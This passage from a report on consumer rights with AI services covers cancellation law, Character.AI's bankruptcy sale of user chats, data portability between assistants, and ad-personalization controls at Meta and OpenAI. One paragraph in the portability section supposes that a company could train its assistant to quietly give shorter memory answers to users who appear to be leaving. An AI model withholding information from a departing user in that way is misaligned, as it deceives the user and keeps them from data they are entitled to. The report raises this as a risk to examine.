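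Even small obstacles to canceling can make a company money because people don't keep track of what they are paying for. Sheil and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 million card accounts in which subscribers were more likely to cancel in the months when their bank replaced the card. The replacement interrupted automatic renewal, so people had to decide again whether to subscribe, even though the product hadn't changed.

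### The law on canceling in the United States

American law calls these arrangements negative options. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines the term as any sales arrangement in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to be charged. A familiar example is a free trial that turns into a paid plan.

In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, adopted the click-to-cancel rule, which required companies to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. Techdirt's *New FTC Rules Make It Easier To Cancel Services* (2024) welcomed the rule. It was very nearly the matched-pair test, since it used the company's own sign-up page as the standard instead of setting an acceptable number of clicks.

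The cancellation requirement never took effect. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule after gym companies, marketers and insurers sued. In *click to cancel*, Bode blames judges appointed by President Trump and a wider campaign to weaken regulators. The court gave a narrower reason, that the FTC had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis the law requires for rules with a large economic effect. The judges did not decide that the agency lacks the power to require easy cancellation.

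The Amazon case shows how much the FTC could do without the rule. It had sued Amazon in 2023 under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that requires online sellers to provide simple ways to stop recurring charges. In September 2025, about two months after a court struck down the rule, the FTC announced that Amazon would pay $2.5 billion to settle, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to customers. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and to let members cancel the same way they joined. Amazon thus accepted much of what the rule would have required of all companies that sell subscriptions. But enforcing the law through lawsuits can be slow. This case took more than two years, and companies can dispute what the law means by "simple."

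States and cities have responded to this gap with their own rules. Bode reports that New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 and that Lina Khan, the former FTC chair behind the federal rule, has advised the city's mayor. In *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*, Williams (2026) describes wide public support for such laws. As of late 2026, the federal statute covers every American who subscribes online, but how precisely the law specifies the cancellation process depends on where the subscriber lives.

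A law requiring a cancellation button doesn't guarantee that websites will have one, either. Germany has required one since July 2022, but a federation of consumer groups that checked some 840 German websites that year found no button on 349 of them. Sheil and colleagues joined eight German news sites and could cancel in two steps on only three.

We can't tell from this how ChatGPT, Claude or Replika treats a subscriber who wants to cancel, and it would be unfair to assume that AI companies behave like newspapers. But the same method would work, since an AI plan is also a digital product that people buy online by the month. A Texan and a Californian could each buy the same $20 plan and cancel it a week later. If the Texan met an extra step, the company couldn't explain it as a technical limitation, because it would already be offering Californians a process without that step. The testers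 should buy the plan on the company's own website, because Apple or Google controls the cancellation screen for subscriptions bought through a phone's app store.

### Deleting an account

Canceling a plan stops the payments but usually doesn't delete the account or its contents. Users have to delete the account separately, and in 2025, Character.AI users who tried to do so saw a prompt that mentioned "the love that we shared."

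A warning at this point is reasonable, because deletion is permanent, people do press the wrong button, and users who haven't saved their old conversations, where the app allows it, ought to know they are about to lose them. But the warning doesn't need to mention love. That line, written as if the company's settings page were part of the relationship, suggests that leaving will hurt someone, as the needy farewells in De Freitas's audit do.

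The deletion prompt is in one respect stronger evidence than the farewells. A chatbot's replies vary between conversations, and its makers may never have seen them, but the text of a deletion screen is normally fixed, and somebody at the company writes or approves it. Character.AI could say that the wording was a joke in keeping with a playful product, and perhaps it was. A fair check is whether the company also made jokes that might discourage people from joining, for instance by warning new users at sign-up that they might fall in love and find it painful to leave.

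One sentence on a screen puts only mild pressure on users, and they could click past it. Within about a year, they had a much more serious reason to care whether deletion worked.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts, including by selling assets, under a court's supervision. The company planned to sell all or nearly all of its assets, including users' conversations. Every user's chats were now part of an estate that creditors had a claim on, which raised the question of whether users could take them back before the sale.

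The law gives customers some protection, depending on the company's privacy policy. Under Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company whose policy promised not to pass on personal information can sell it only in a way that fits the policy, or after two further steps. First, the government appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on how the sale would affect customers. Then the court must approve the sale in light of its circumstances and find no violation of other law. If the policy already allowed the transfer, the company can skip both steps.

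Each side read the privacy policy in its own favor. The company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer (anoni.net, *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026), while the state attorneys general said that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). Both can be right, because privacy policies commonly promise not to sell personal information and then, further down, make an exception for a merger, a bankruptcy or a sale of the business. A lawyer will read the exception as part of the promise, but a 19-year-old telling a chatbot about a breakup has probably read neither, so it is a stretch to call the transfer that user's choice.

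The US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department, asked for an ombudsman on October 27, and 39 states and the District of Columbia also wanted one. On October 30, the judge encouraged Character.ai to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The states also set out nine conditions for handling user data, but the company's 48-page draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

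Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was incorporated on November 13, and the next day Character.AI named it as the opening bidder for the app and its data, at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep secret who was behind the firm. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

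The closest evidence on withdrawal is the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract depended on a court order that would transfer the chats to the buyer without further consent from users. The contract's privacy promises ended when the sale closed, and Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, likewise found that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Users who did nothing would have their conversations transferred.

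That left people to act for themselves, and the obvious way was to delete their accounts. To do that in time, they had to know about the sale. Character.AI posted the court's notice on its blog on November 5, 26 days before the auction, under the title *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The notice is a legal document that begins with a case number and takes nine minutes to read, by the blog's estimate. Someone who had stopped using the app a year earlier had little reason to look at its blog, but their chats were part of the sale too.

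Users who delete their accounts to withhold their history also lose their characters, much as people who object to Meta's ad targeting have to give up Meta AI. Deletion withholds the chats only if the company also removes them from everything it hands over, including backups. The sale also included Character.AI's models. If the company had trained them on users' conversations, deleting an account would not remove what the models had already learned.

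By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Their attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears," Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025 as a safety measure, but a year later it still held what many of them had written.

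The auction took place on December 1. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had opened the bidding for a different set of assets, bought a license to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims for $20 million. Even if the whole $24.7 million was for the accounts and none of it for the brand, the app or the models, it comes to less than $1.20 per account. Few users could have affected the price by leaving individually, but a prominent opt-out might have affected it if millions had used it.

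The company replied the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). User data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said that the safety of the community had remained a priority and that the new owner was committed to the same standards. Excluding minors is a real concession to the states' central objection. But it depends on the company knowing which users are minors, and it does not cover adults, who hold about nine tenths of the accounts. The states still oppose the sale, which needs the court's approval at a hearing in December.

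Character.AI has a better argument than the ones it has relied on most, which is that many users want their chats to move. Someone who has spent two years with a character would be dismayed to find it wiped because they missed an email asking for consent. That supports transferring chats by default and giving people a simple way to refuse, but it doesn't justify transferring them without asking.

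The company also had creditors to pay, and bankruptcy law required it to seek a good price. It had never said that users should decide what happens to their data. When it appealed to user choice in the Garcia case, it was defending only people's choice of what to hear. The sale therefore treats users poorly but doesn't contradict that argument. It is still awkward that a company that had invoked its users' rights in court needed another court's permission to move their conversations without asking them.

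## Can users take their data elsewhere?

If the court approves the sale of Character.AI, the buyer will get users' chats together with the app that makes them work. A user who moves to another service alone has to make do with files, and the files may leave out what that user values most. Someone who has used an assistant for years may want to take:

- *chat logs*, the text of what the user and the assistant wrote
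- *saved memories*, short notes such as a child's name or a dislike of bullet points
- an *inferred profile*, meaning whatever the system has concluded about the user without being told
- *custom instructions*, the user's standing orders about how the assistant should answer
- the *character or persona* that the user has grown used to.

Custom instructions are easy to move because the user wrote them and can copy them from a settings page. The persona is the hardest to move because it depends on the model and the company's instructions as well as what the user supplied. The GPT-4o admirers who built their own versions needed developer access to the same model, which an export file would not have given them.

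### What the companies let people take

A ChatGPT user can request an export in five clicks on the website, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. OpenAI then sends a download link, which can take up to seven days to arrive, though the research group Epoch AI, which has a tool for analyzing these files, tells people to expect it within a few minutes to a few hours. The link expires 24 hours after it arrives. It downloads a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a text format that software can read easily, and a viewer for searching them in a browser. Free and paid consumer plans all include the export, but people with a business account have to ask whoever runs their workspace.

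OpenAI warns that the file can contain sensitive information, and it may ask people to prove that they own the account. A link that expires quickly makes sense for the same reason, but OpenAI also requires users to be signed in to the account when they download the file, which stops a thief who has only the link. Someone who is traveling on the day the link arrives has to request the file again. Keeping the link active for a week instead of a day would weaken security only slightly.

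Memories are harder to export. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to view, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers, but doesn't describe a way to export it. Users can read a summary, which OpenAI says may omit details, or ask ChatGPT what it remembers. One technical reason is that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail, so much of what it "remembers" isn't on any list. But OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chats, so exporting those should be simple.

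Anthropic does better on memory. Claude users can import and export memories, according to *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) from the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works with technology companies to make personal data easier to move. MemoryPlugin, which sells memory tools, says that Claude's general data export includes a file of memories, though the settings page has no button for copying them all at once.

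Exporting chats from Claude is harder. The most detailed account comes from a Taiwanese journalist, 蘇 (2026), in *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家，記憶、對話紀錄、Skills轉移教學一次看*, who tested moving between Claude and ChatGPT in both directions. Users can request the export on the website or the desktop app but not on a phone. Anthropic then emails a link to a file that contains only more links. The user has to open the file in a text editor, find the right web address, paste it into a browser and unzip the download. Anthropic may have to split large exports into several files, and the links need protecting because anyone who has them can download the chats. A web page with download buttons would meet both needs without making users search a text file for the addresses.

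Google lets people download their Gemini activity through Takeout, its general export service. There is much less public information about companion apps. An October 2026 audit of 30 AI products is little help here because it was designed to find controls that limit a practice, so it probably missed some export controls.

Inflection offered its companion chatbot, Pi, as a supportive personal AI. The Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) announced that the Initiative and Inflection would work on a common format for conversation histories, and they later released one. By then Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and Inflection was turning to business customers, so it had less to lose than its rivals if users left.

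Even a complete chat log is a poor substitute for a companion, because another app that imported it would reply using a different model. On Character.AI, another user may also have created the character, which gives the company a fair reason not to share the character's description with everyone who has chatted with it.

### How memory import works

In March 2026 both Anthropic and Google were promoting tools that let new users bring memories from a competitor. Some of the demand was political. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentioned OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense as a reason people might want to leave. The two tools work in much the same way:

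1. The user opens the new service's import page and copies a ready-made prompt.
2. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant. It asks for everything the assistant has stored or learned about the user.
3. The old assistant writes out what it remembers as ordinary text.
4. The user copies that text and pastes it into the new service.
5. The new service picks out the facts it can use and stores them in its own memory.

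Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, observed that Anthropic's import feature "is a prompt." The version he recorded on March 1 asked the old assistant for the user's instructions, personal details, projects and preferences, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. It also told the assistant not to summarize and to say at the end whether anything was missing. Tom's Guide tried the process in *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* and found it surprisingly simple.

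Users can retrieve their memories without the old company's help by asking its assistant for them. An assistant that uses memories to personalize its answers can generally also repeat them. In the past, the two companies would have had to agree on a file format, or someone would have had to write software to translate between them. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* pointed out that this problem largely disappears if the importing model can make sense of data in any format. 9to5Mac noted that people can use the same prompt to move between any chatbots that have memory.

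A company that wanted to stop users from getting their data by asking its assistant would have to block questions like "What do you remember about me?", which OpenAI's help page suggests asking. More subtly, it could train the assistant to give shorter answers to users who seem to be leaving. No company is known to do this, but users would struggle to notice if one did. The prompt that Willison recorded would make departing users easier to detect, because its first sentence states that the user is moving to another service. The prompt that Tom's Guide printed doesn't mention the move.

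The method also loses information, starting with anything the old assistant leaves out. ChatGPT looks up past chats when they seem relevant, so a single question is unlikely to retrieve everything ChatGPT could use. The list may be incomplete even if the assistant says otherwise, because it may not be able to check.

Users can lose more data when they import it into Claude. Anthropic describes the import as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, because it designed Claude's memory for work collaboration. A consultant moving from ChatGPT may lose little, but someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a divorce may find that Claude kept details about their job and left out the marriage. That user can review the imported memories, which Claude stores as separate entries, and add the missing facts by hand.

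The inferred profile raises a different problem because the user never wrote it. When Google launched its tool, it showed a mock-up of an imported "memory log", described in the log's own text as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, argues that such a log records a system's interpretation of what people meant more than what they said. If the old assistant guessed wrong, the mistake carries over to the new service, where it looks like something the user stated.

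Companies may also prefer to hide their inferences about users. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, as saying that when Bing first got a memory, the team planned to let people see and edit their profiles. People objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies," so the team hid the profiles. This avoided offending people, but it also left them unable to correct their profiles or take them elsewhere, including those who had the most reason to want a correction because an entry had offended them. Parakhin was talking only about Bing, so his remark doesn't show that other assistants keep hidden profiles.

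### Arriving and leaving compared

Google has done the most for users arriving from other AI apps. In *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), a Google product manager announced that users could import whole chat histories as well as memories, then search the old conversations and continue them in Gemini. Users can upload up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps*. Google says that Gemini imports only the text of the chats, not images or files. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives click-by-click directions for exporting from ChatGPT and Claude.

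Google was still advertising the service in November in *ICYMI* (2026), and it has an obvious commercial interest in doing so. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) told the advertising industry to expect a "substantial impact," since each import could give Google years of information about another company's former customer.

Anthropic invites new users to import their memories but not their chats. OpenAI has added a limited import tool. 蘇 found that, as of September 2026, ChatGPT's desktop app could import work settings and Skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) from Claude, but had no equivalent tool for memories. The recommended way to transfer memories was to export Claude's chats, have Claude condense them into a file, upload it to ChatGPT and ask ChatGPT to save the useful facts.

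| Company | What an arriving user can bring | What a departing user can take |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Skills and settings from Claude; memories only through a file the user prepares | Chats in a ZIP file within seven days; memories by asking ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Memories, mainly about work; no chat histories | Chats, from the website or desktop app; memories |
| Google | Memories and the text of chats | Gemini activity, through Takeout |

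OpenAI makes it hard to bring conversations in even from another ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, someone with two accounts can upload an exported file for ChatGPT to consult, but this doesn't restore the old chats. In *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's forum, brad_wang asked for a way to merge accounts, and the reply included a promise to log the idea and the same workaround. This user wanted to stay with OpenAI, so the missing feature looks more like a low priority than a way of trapping people.

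ChatGPT's lack of a memory import tool is a small inconvenience for new users, because they can run Anthropic's prompt in Claude and ask ChatGPT to remember the answer. The lack of a chat import tool matters more, since no prompt can transfer thousands of conversations. It is therefore easier to take chats out of ChatGPT than to bring them in, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a company trying to lock users in. OpenAI also needs an import tool less than its competitors do, because it already has more than a billion users.

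Speed is a less useful comparison. Pasting in a memory takes a minute and a ChatGPT export can take a week, but the export may contain several years of conversations and files, while the memory is a page of text. It would be fairer to compare Google's chat import with its chat export, or importing a memory into Claude with exporting one.

### What European law requires

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another company, or have the first company send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means, based on the person's consent or a contract with them.

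The right covers only data that users have "provided." The AI Downside's blog post *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this includes what people gave the service and what the service observed about them, but not what the system inferred or generated. On a strict reading, users have a right to their own messages but not to the chatbot's replies. They could demand a memory they had dictated, such as "I'm a vegetarian," but not the system's inference that they are lonely. Article 15, the right of access, does cover personal data that a company has inferred. It entitles people to a copy, but not to have that copy sent to a competitor.

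OpenAI and Anthropic go beyond this minimum by exporting whole conversations, but they do less to support direct transfers to other services. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026) found that, with few exceptions, these transfers were still a work in progress, and expressed doubt that technical feasibility was the obstacle.

Other people's privacy is a better reason for caution. Under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of others, and private chats are full of details about other people. Someone who moves a long conversation about a sister's drinking gives a second company information that the sister never agreed to share with the first. That is a reason to let users choose which chats to send, but a weak reason to refuse a download to someone who can already read the same words on the screen. The concern applies equally to imports, so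 a company that raises it about exports should also raise it about the chats new users bring in.

Google's import tools were not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland at launch. People there had a legal right to take their data out of ChatGPT but couldn't move it to the most convenient place. Google gave no reason, but privacy law may have made it cautious, because importing a user's chat history means taking responsibility for data about everyone mentioned in it.

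It is unclear whether another EU law, the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers consumer chatbots. Its rules on data from connected devices cover virtual assistants only to the extent that they interact with such a device, as when a voice assistant controls a thermostat. A separate set of rules helps customers switch between "data processing services," which mainly means cloud computing but can include online software. These services must give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with their needs. ChatGPT runs on such a pool, but its users are buying answers rather than computing, so a lawyer could argue either side. If the switching rules do apply, the data users could export would include the chatbot's output as well as their own input, with exceptions for trade secrets and intellectual property.

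Regulators may require AI companies to make data easier to move. The Data Transfer Initiative reported in March that the Open Markets Institute and others had asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act. Among other duties, the act requires the largest platforms to give users continuous, real-time access to their data, which would be far more useful than a ZIP file a week later. In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act has substantial portability requirements, but they apply to social media.

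### Barriers and proposals

In September 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative called progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete." It also described a new difficulty as assistants increasingly work as agents, which use tools and take actions for the user. The information that personalizes an agent may be scattered across files, permissions and working notes. This makes it harder to know what to copy when moving an agent that has managed someone's calendar for a year than when moving a chat history.

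In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, a conference talk about online services in general, Borem and Dusseault (2026) named three obstacles: tools that are hard to use, systems that don't work together, and services that don't trust each other. Based on prototypes, they argued that any company could offer a well-designed transfer. Dusseault is the Data Transfer Initiative's chief technology officer, so the talk doesn't independently confirm the nonprofit's view. For chatbots, incompatibility is a smaller obstacle now that models can read one another's files, but companies still need to trust the recipient, because sending a person's chats to an impostor or a careless start-up would help cause a leak.

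The Data Transfer Initiative proposes a registry that vets the companies receiving data. In *AI & Data Portability*, it calls for security checks on both sides of a direct transfer and for reciprocity, meaning that a service that imports data should also export it on the same terms. Its principles also cover the data a service uses to customize its behavior. Under those principles, Google's chat import would need an equally good export, and ChatGPT's memories would have to be portable.

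*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that in a war zone, a downloaded, readable record of everything a person has told an AI could endanger them at a checkpoint. A direct transfer between companies would leave no such file on the person's phone. Security is therefore sometimes a reason to improve portability, though companies more often have reason to cite it to justify delay.

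The same article describes Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that lets people decide what to move to a new service. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations about subjects such as health or money. The user then chooses which conversations to keep, blacks out details and saves a copy. For now, people have to install the programming language Python and review their conversations one at a time, which rules out most people who might need the tool. The center built it as a demonstration to prompt AI companies to act, and the method is simple enough for them to add to their own export pages.

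A more ambitious idea is to keep memory outside the assistants. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a Stanford report, proposes a Human Context Protocol, under which people would control a lasting store of information about themselves and share parts of it with different services for different purposes. Someone could let a tutor see their exam results but not their medical history. To change assistants, they would give the new one permission to read the store instead of exporting their data.

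But the companies would have to agree to read from that store and, more importantly, to write what they learn back into it. The report argues that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time, so the companies with the most history have a strong reason to refuse. A community project called Portable AI Memory has tried to get around this by defining a common format and working out how to convert existing exports to it. OpenAI doesn't support the format, and the project's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* warns developers that companies may change their export files without notice.

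## Can users refuse personalization and advertising?

Someone who dislikes how an assistant uses their conversations may only want to change a setting, not switch to a competitor. Meta and OpenAI both fund free assistants with advertising and tell users that they are in control. OpenAI lets users stop their past chats from shaping the ads they see, but in most countries Meta does not.

### Meta's use of AI chats

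Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to its AI features to choose ads, posts and videos for them on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reported that users would be unable to opt out and that Meta would begin notifying people on October 7. Meta excluded conversations from before December 16.

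Meta presented chats as one more signal alongside the posts and likes it already used. In its example, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots, as they might after liking a hiking page. Christy Harris, a privacy and data policy manager at Meta, told reporters that people already thought the company was doing this, according to Roytburg. Meta also had a clear financial motive. Zuckerberg had said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn revenue from ads or subscriptions, and advertising made up 98% of the company's projected $196 billion in annual revenue, Fortune (2025) noted.

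The comparison with likes is a stretch, because a conversation can reveal much more than a like. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy." If people expect their chats to shape their ads, as Harris says, and like the results, few would use an off switch, and offering one would cost Meta little. A large cost would mean that many people don't want their chats used this way. Meta could reply that people turn off data settings without considering what they lose, but that implies users choose badly, and Zuckerberg told Patel that outsiders who think so are usually wrong.

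Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about their religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. This promise covers only ads. Someone who asks about a diagnosis shouldn't get drug ads as a result, but the promise doesn't rule out showing them a series of videos about the illness.

The policy also initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) described this exemption as temporary, and Meta said it hoped to offer the more personalized experience everywhere soon.

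Elsewhere, people can use Meta's Ad Preferences to see fewer ads on a topic or block individual advertisers, but Meta still uses their chats. If someone hasn't added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, where people link their Meta accounts, Meta doesn't use their WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI to personalize their other accounts. A person could therefore keep their chats away from Instagram by using the assistant only on an unlinked WhatsApp account, though Meta doesn't present this as a way of opting out.

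A newer option is Incognito Chat. Meta said in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that it would not save these conversations and that messages would disappear by default. That should leave little for ad targeting to use. But users lose the record of their conversations, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) cautioned that outsiders still had questions about how to verify the privacy claims.

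Meta may still collect information about users who avoid Meta AI altogether. Naidu (2025) compared versions of Instagram's privacy policy in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* and found that the new one also covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. If a friend asks Meta AI for advice about someone's divorce, the policy lets Meta collect what the friend wrote. This doesn't show that Meta uses the information to target the person getting divorced, but that person has no setting to prevent it.

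### What Meta changed in 2026

Many businesses tell Meta what people do on the businesses' websites and apps, such as which games they play or what they buy. Meta used this information for ads, and in June 2026 it announced that it would also use the information to shape people's feeds and Meta AI's answers to them. Meta explained in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it was replacing two settings with one.

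Meta dropped "Your activity off Meta technologies," a setting that let people disconnect this information from their accounts. It kept and expanded "Activity from other businesses," which lets them tell Meta not to use the information to personalize ads or other content. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that turning personalization off doesn't stop Meta from collecting the data. People can therefore limit more uses of the data than before, but they can no longer disconnect it from their accounts. Engadget's *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads* reported that Meta had begun introducing the expanded setting country by country in July.

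Meta already offers a switch that stops a tent bought on another company's website from influencing a user's ads, feeds and AI answers. It offers no such switch for a conversation about tents with Meta AI, although the existing one suggests that keeping chats out of advertising would not be too difficult. One possible reason for the difference, unrelated to what users want, is that Meta collects the chats on its own service, whereas the purchase data comes from elsewhere and attracts more legal scrutiny.

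### ChatGPT's ad controls

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and shows them to adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI argued in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising pays for wider access to better models. The company doesn't give advertisers people's conversations, and it says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Its system chooses the ads, and users can change some of the information it uses to do so.

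| Control | Default | What it leaves running | Price to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalize ads | On in OpenAI's illustration; off in Europe until the user agrees | Ads based on the current chat, general location and language | Less relevant ads |
| Past chats and memory | On in OpenAI's illustration | Ads based on the current chat and on how the user responds to ads | Less relevant ads |
| Delete ads data | The user has to ask | Future ads; the deleted data stays on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days | None |
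| Hide an ad | The user has to ask | Every other ad | None |
| Temporary Chat | Off | No ads in that chat | ChatGPT neither uses nor updates its memory |
| Ads-Free on the Free plan | Off | No ads | Fewer messages and the loss of some tools |
| Upgrade to Plus | Off | No ads | $20 a month |

The first control, which turns off personalization, is the closest thing to what Meta's users lack. ChatGPT still shows ads, and someone who asks about mattresses may still see a mattress ad. But according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system no longer chooses ads using the person's other conversations, their history with ads or the topics it has associated with them. People lose no messages or features by turning personalization off.

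OpenAI has said that, in early results, ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and people rarely dismissed them. We can't infer much from the low dismissal rate about whether people want ads, since dismissing one doesn't stop the next. It would be more useful to know how many people turned personalization off, and how many of those who kept it on knew they could turn it off.

Some advertising activity falls outside these controls. OpenAI told marketers in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that it had introduced custom audiences, which help them reach particular groups of customers. The help page for users doesn't mention custom audiences, so people can't tell from it whether turning off personalization removes them from such a group. Advertisers can also add an OpenAI measurement script to their websites that reports page views and purchases to OpenAI.

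OpenAI has a separate setting for advertising its own products. The Keyword reported that the company shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners and that marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can opt out in settings. ChatGPT Plus subscribers don't have these cookies. A free user who wants as little tracking as possible therefore has to know about both this setting and the one for ads shown inside ChatGPT.

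*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for personalized ads, which can draw on earlier chats. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. OpenAI bases these on "legitimate interest," a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The policy also lists a free version without ads but with extra limits.

OpenAI's opt-in protects users less than an earlier account suggested. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported that, under a June 2 policy update, OpenAI would show ads only to people who had explicitly opted in. By late August, the opt-in covered only personalization. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explained that people who decline would still see ads related to their current topic. OpenAI hadn't yet offered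 personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and PPC Land interpreted the promised prompt as the next stage of the same launch.

### A fair exchange or a penalty

Free users who accept fewer messages to avoid ads may also lose tools such as image generation and deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports. Whether this is a fair exchange or a penalty depends largely on what the ads funded.

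As a rough estimate, ads at the Cyber Monday rate bring in about $2.50 a year per ChatGPT user, or 21 cents a month. If an answer costs OpenAI one cent, as in the invented example earlier, that pays for about 21 answers a month. If only a quarter of users see ads, each of them brings in enough for about 83. On these assumptions, OpenAI would make up the lost ad revenue by giving a user one to three fewer answers a day, and ten fewer would save it much more than it lost. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for either limit, so users can't make this comparison before they switch.

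Removing tools from users who refuse ads is harder to assess. Generating an image or a research report probably costs much more than a short answer, so OpenAI has a good reason to restrict these tools first. But free users had both in 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. OpenAI says ads allow more access, yet a person who refuses them now can end up with less than free users had then. OpenAI could say that its newer tools cost more to run and that it never promised to keep them free. Even so, a low monthly allowance would match the cost more closely than removing a tool.

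The option's design also steers people a little toward keeping ads. To remove them, a user opens Settings, selects "Ads controls," then "Change plan to go ad-free," then "Reduce message limits," and confirms. The last button before confirmation is labeled with the drawback instead of the removal of ads. When users later reach a limit and are most likely to regret the choice, a banner may offer to let them upgrade or "Show ads," so one tap can undo a choice that took five steps. The confirmation screen is reasonable because users are about to lose features, and those who haven't reached a limit have to go back through Settings to restore ads.

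People on the Go plan can't use Ads-Free, probably because OpenAI set the plan's price with ad revenue in mind. They pay $8 a month and still see ads, and to avoid them they must either pay more or stop paying and accept the reduced free service. OpenAI could still let Go subscribers accept fewer messages in exchange for no ads, as free users can.

European regulators have objected to a harsher version of this exchange. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for making people in the EU either accept personalized ads or pay for a subscription without ads. The act requires the largest platforms to offer an equivalent service that uses less personal data. ChatGPT's personalization switch would meet that standard fairly well, since using it doesn't change the service. OpenAI charges for removing ads, and a company that relies on ads to fund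 free use has a stronger case for charging for that than for privacy.

### An audit of 30 products

In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues looked at how common these controls are across the industry (*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, 2026). They chose the ten largest technology companies from three business rankings and the ten most valuable AI companies from a *Forbes* list. They added xAI and DeepSeek because their chatbots were among the most used in the United States. Four of the 22 companies, including the chipmaker TSMC, had no suitable product. That left 30 products from 18 companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and several tools for developers. The sample includes none of the companion apps in De Freitas's study.

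The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 search for each product's privacy policies, help pages and developer documents. A second AI agent rechecked the pages, then the researchers read and verified them and added any that were missing. They listed every documented control that lets someone stop or limit a use of data or an AI behavior, 788 in total. The model sorted these controls into categories twice to test its consistency.

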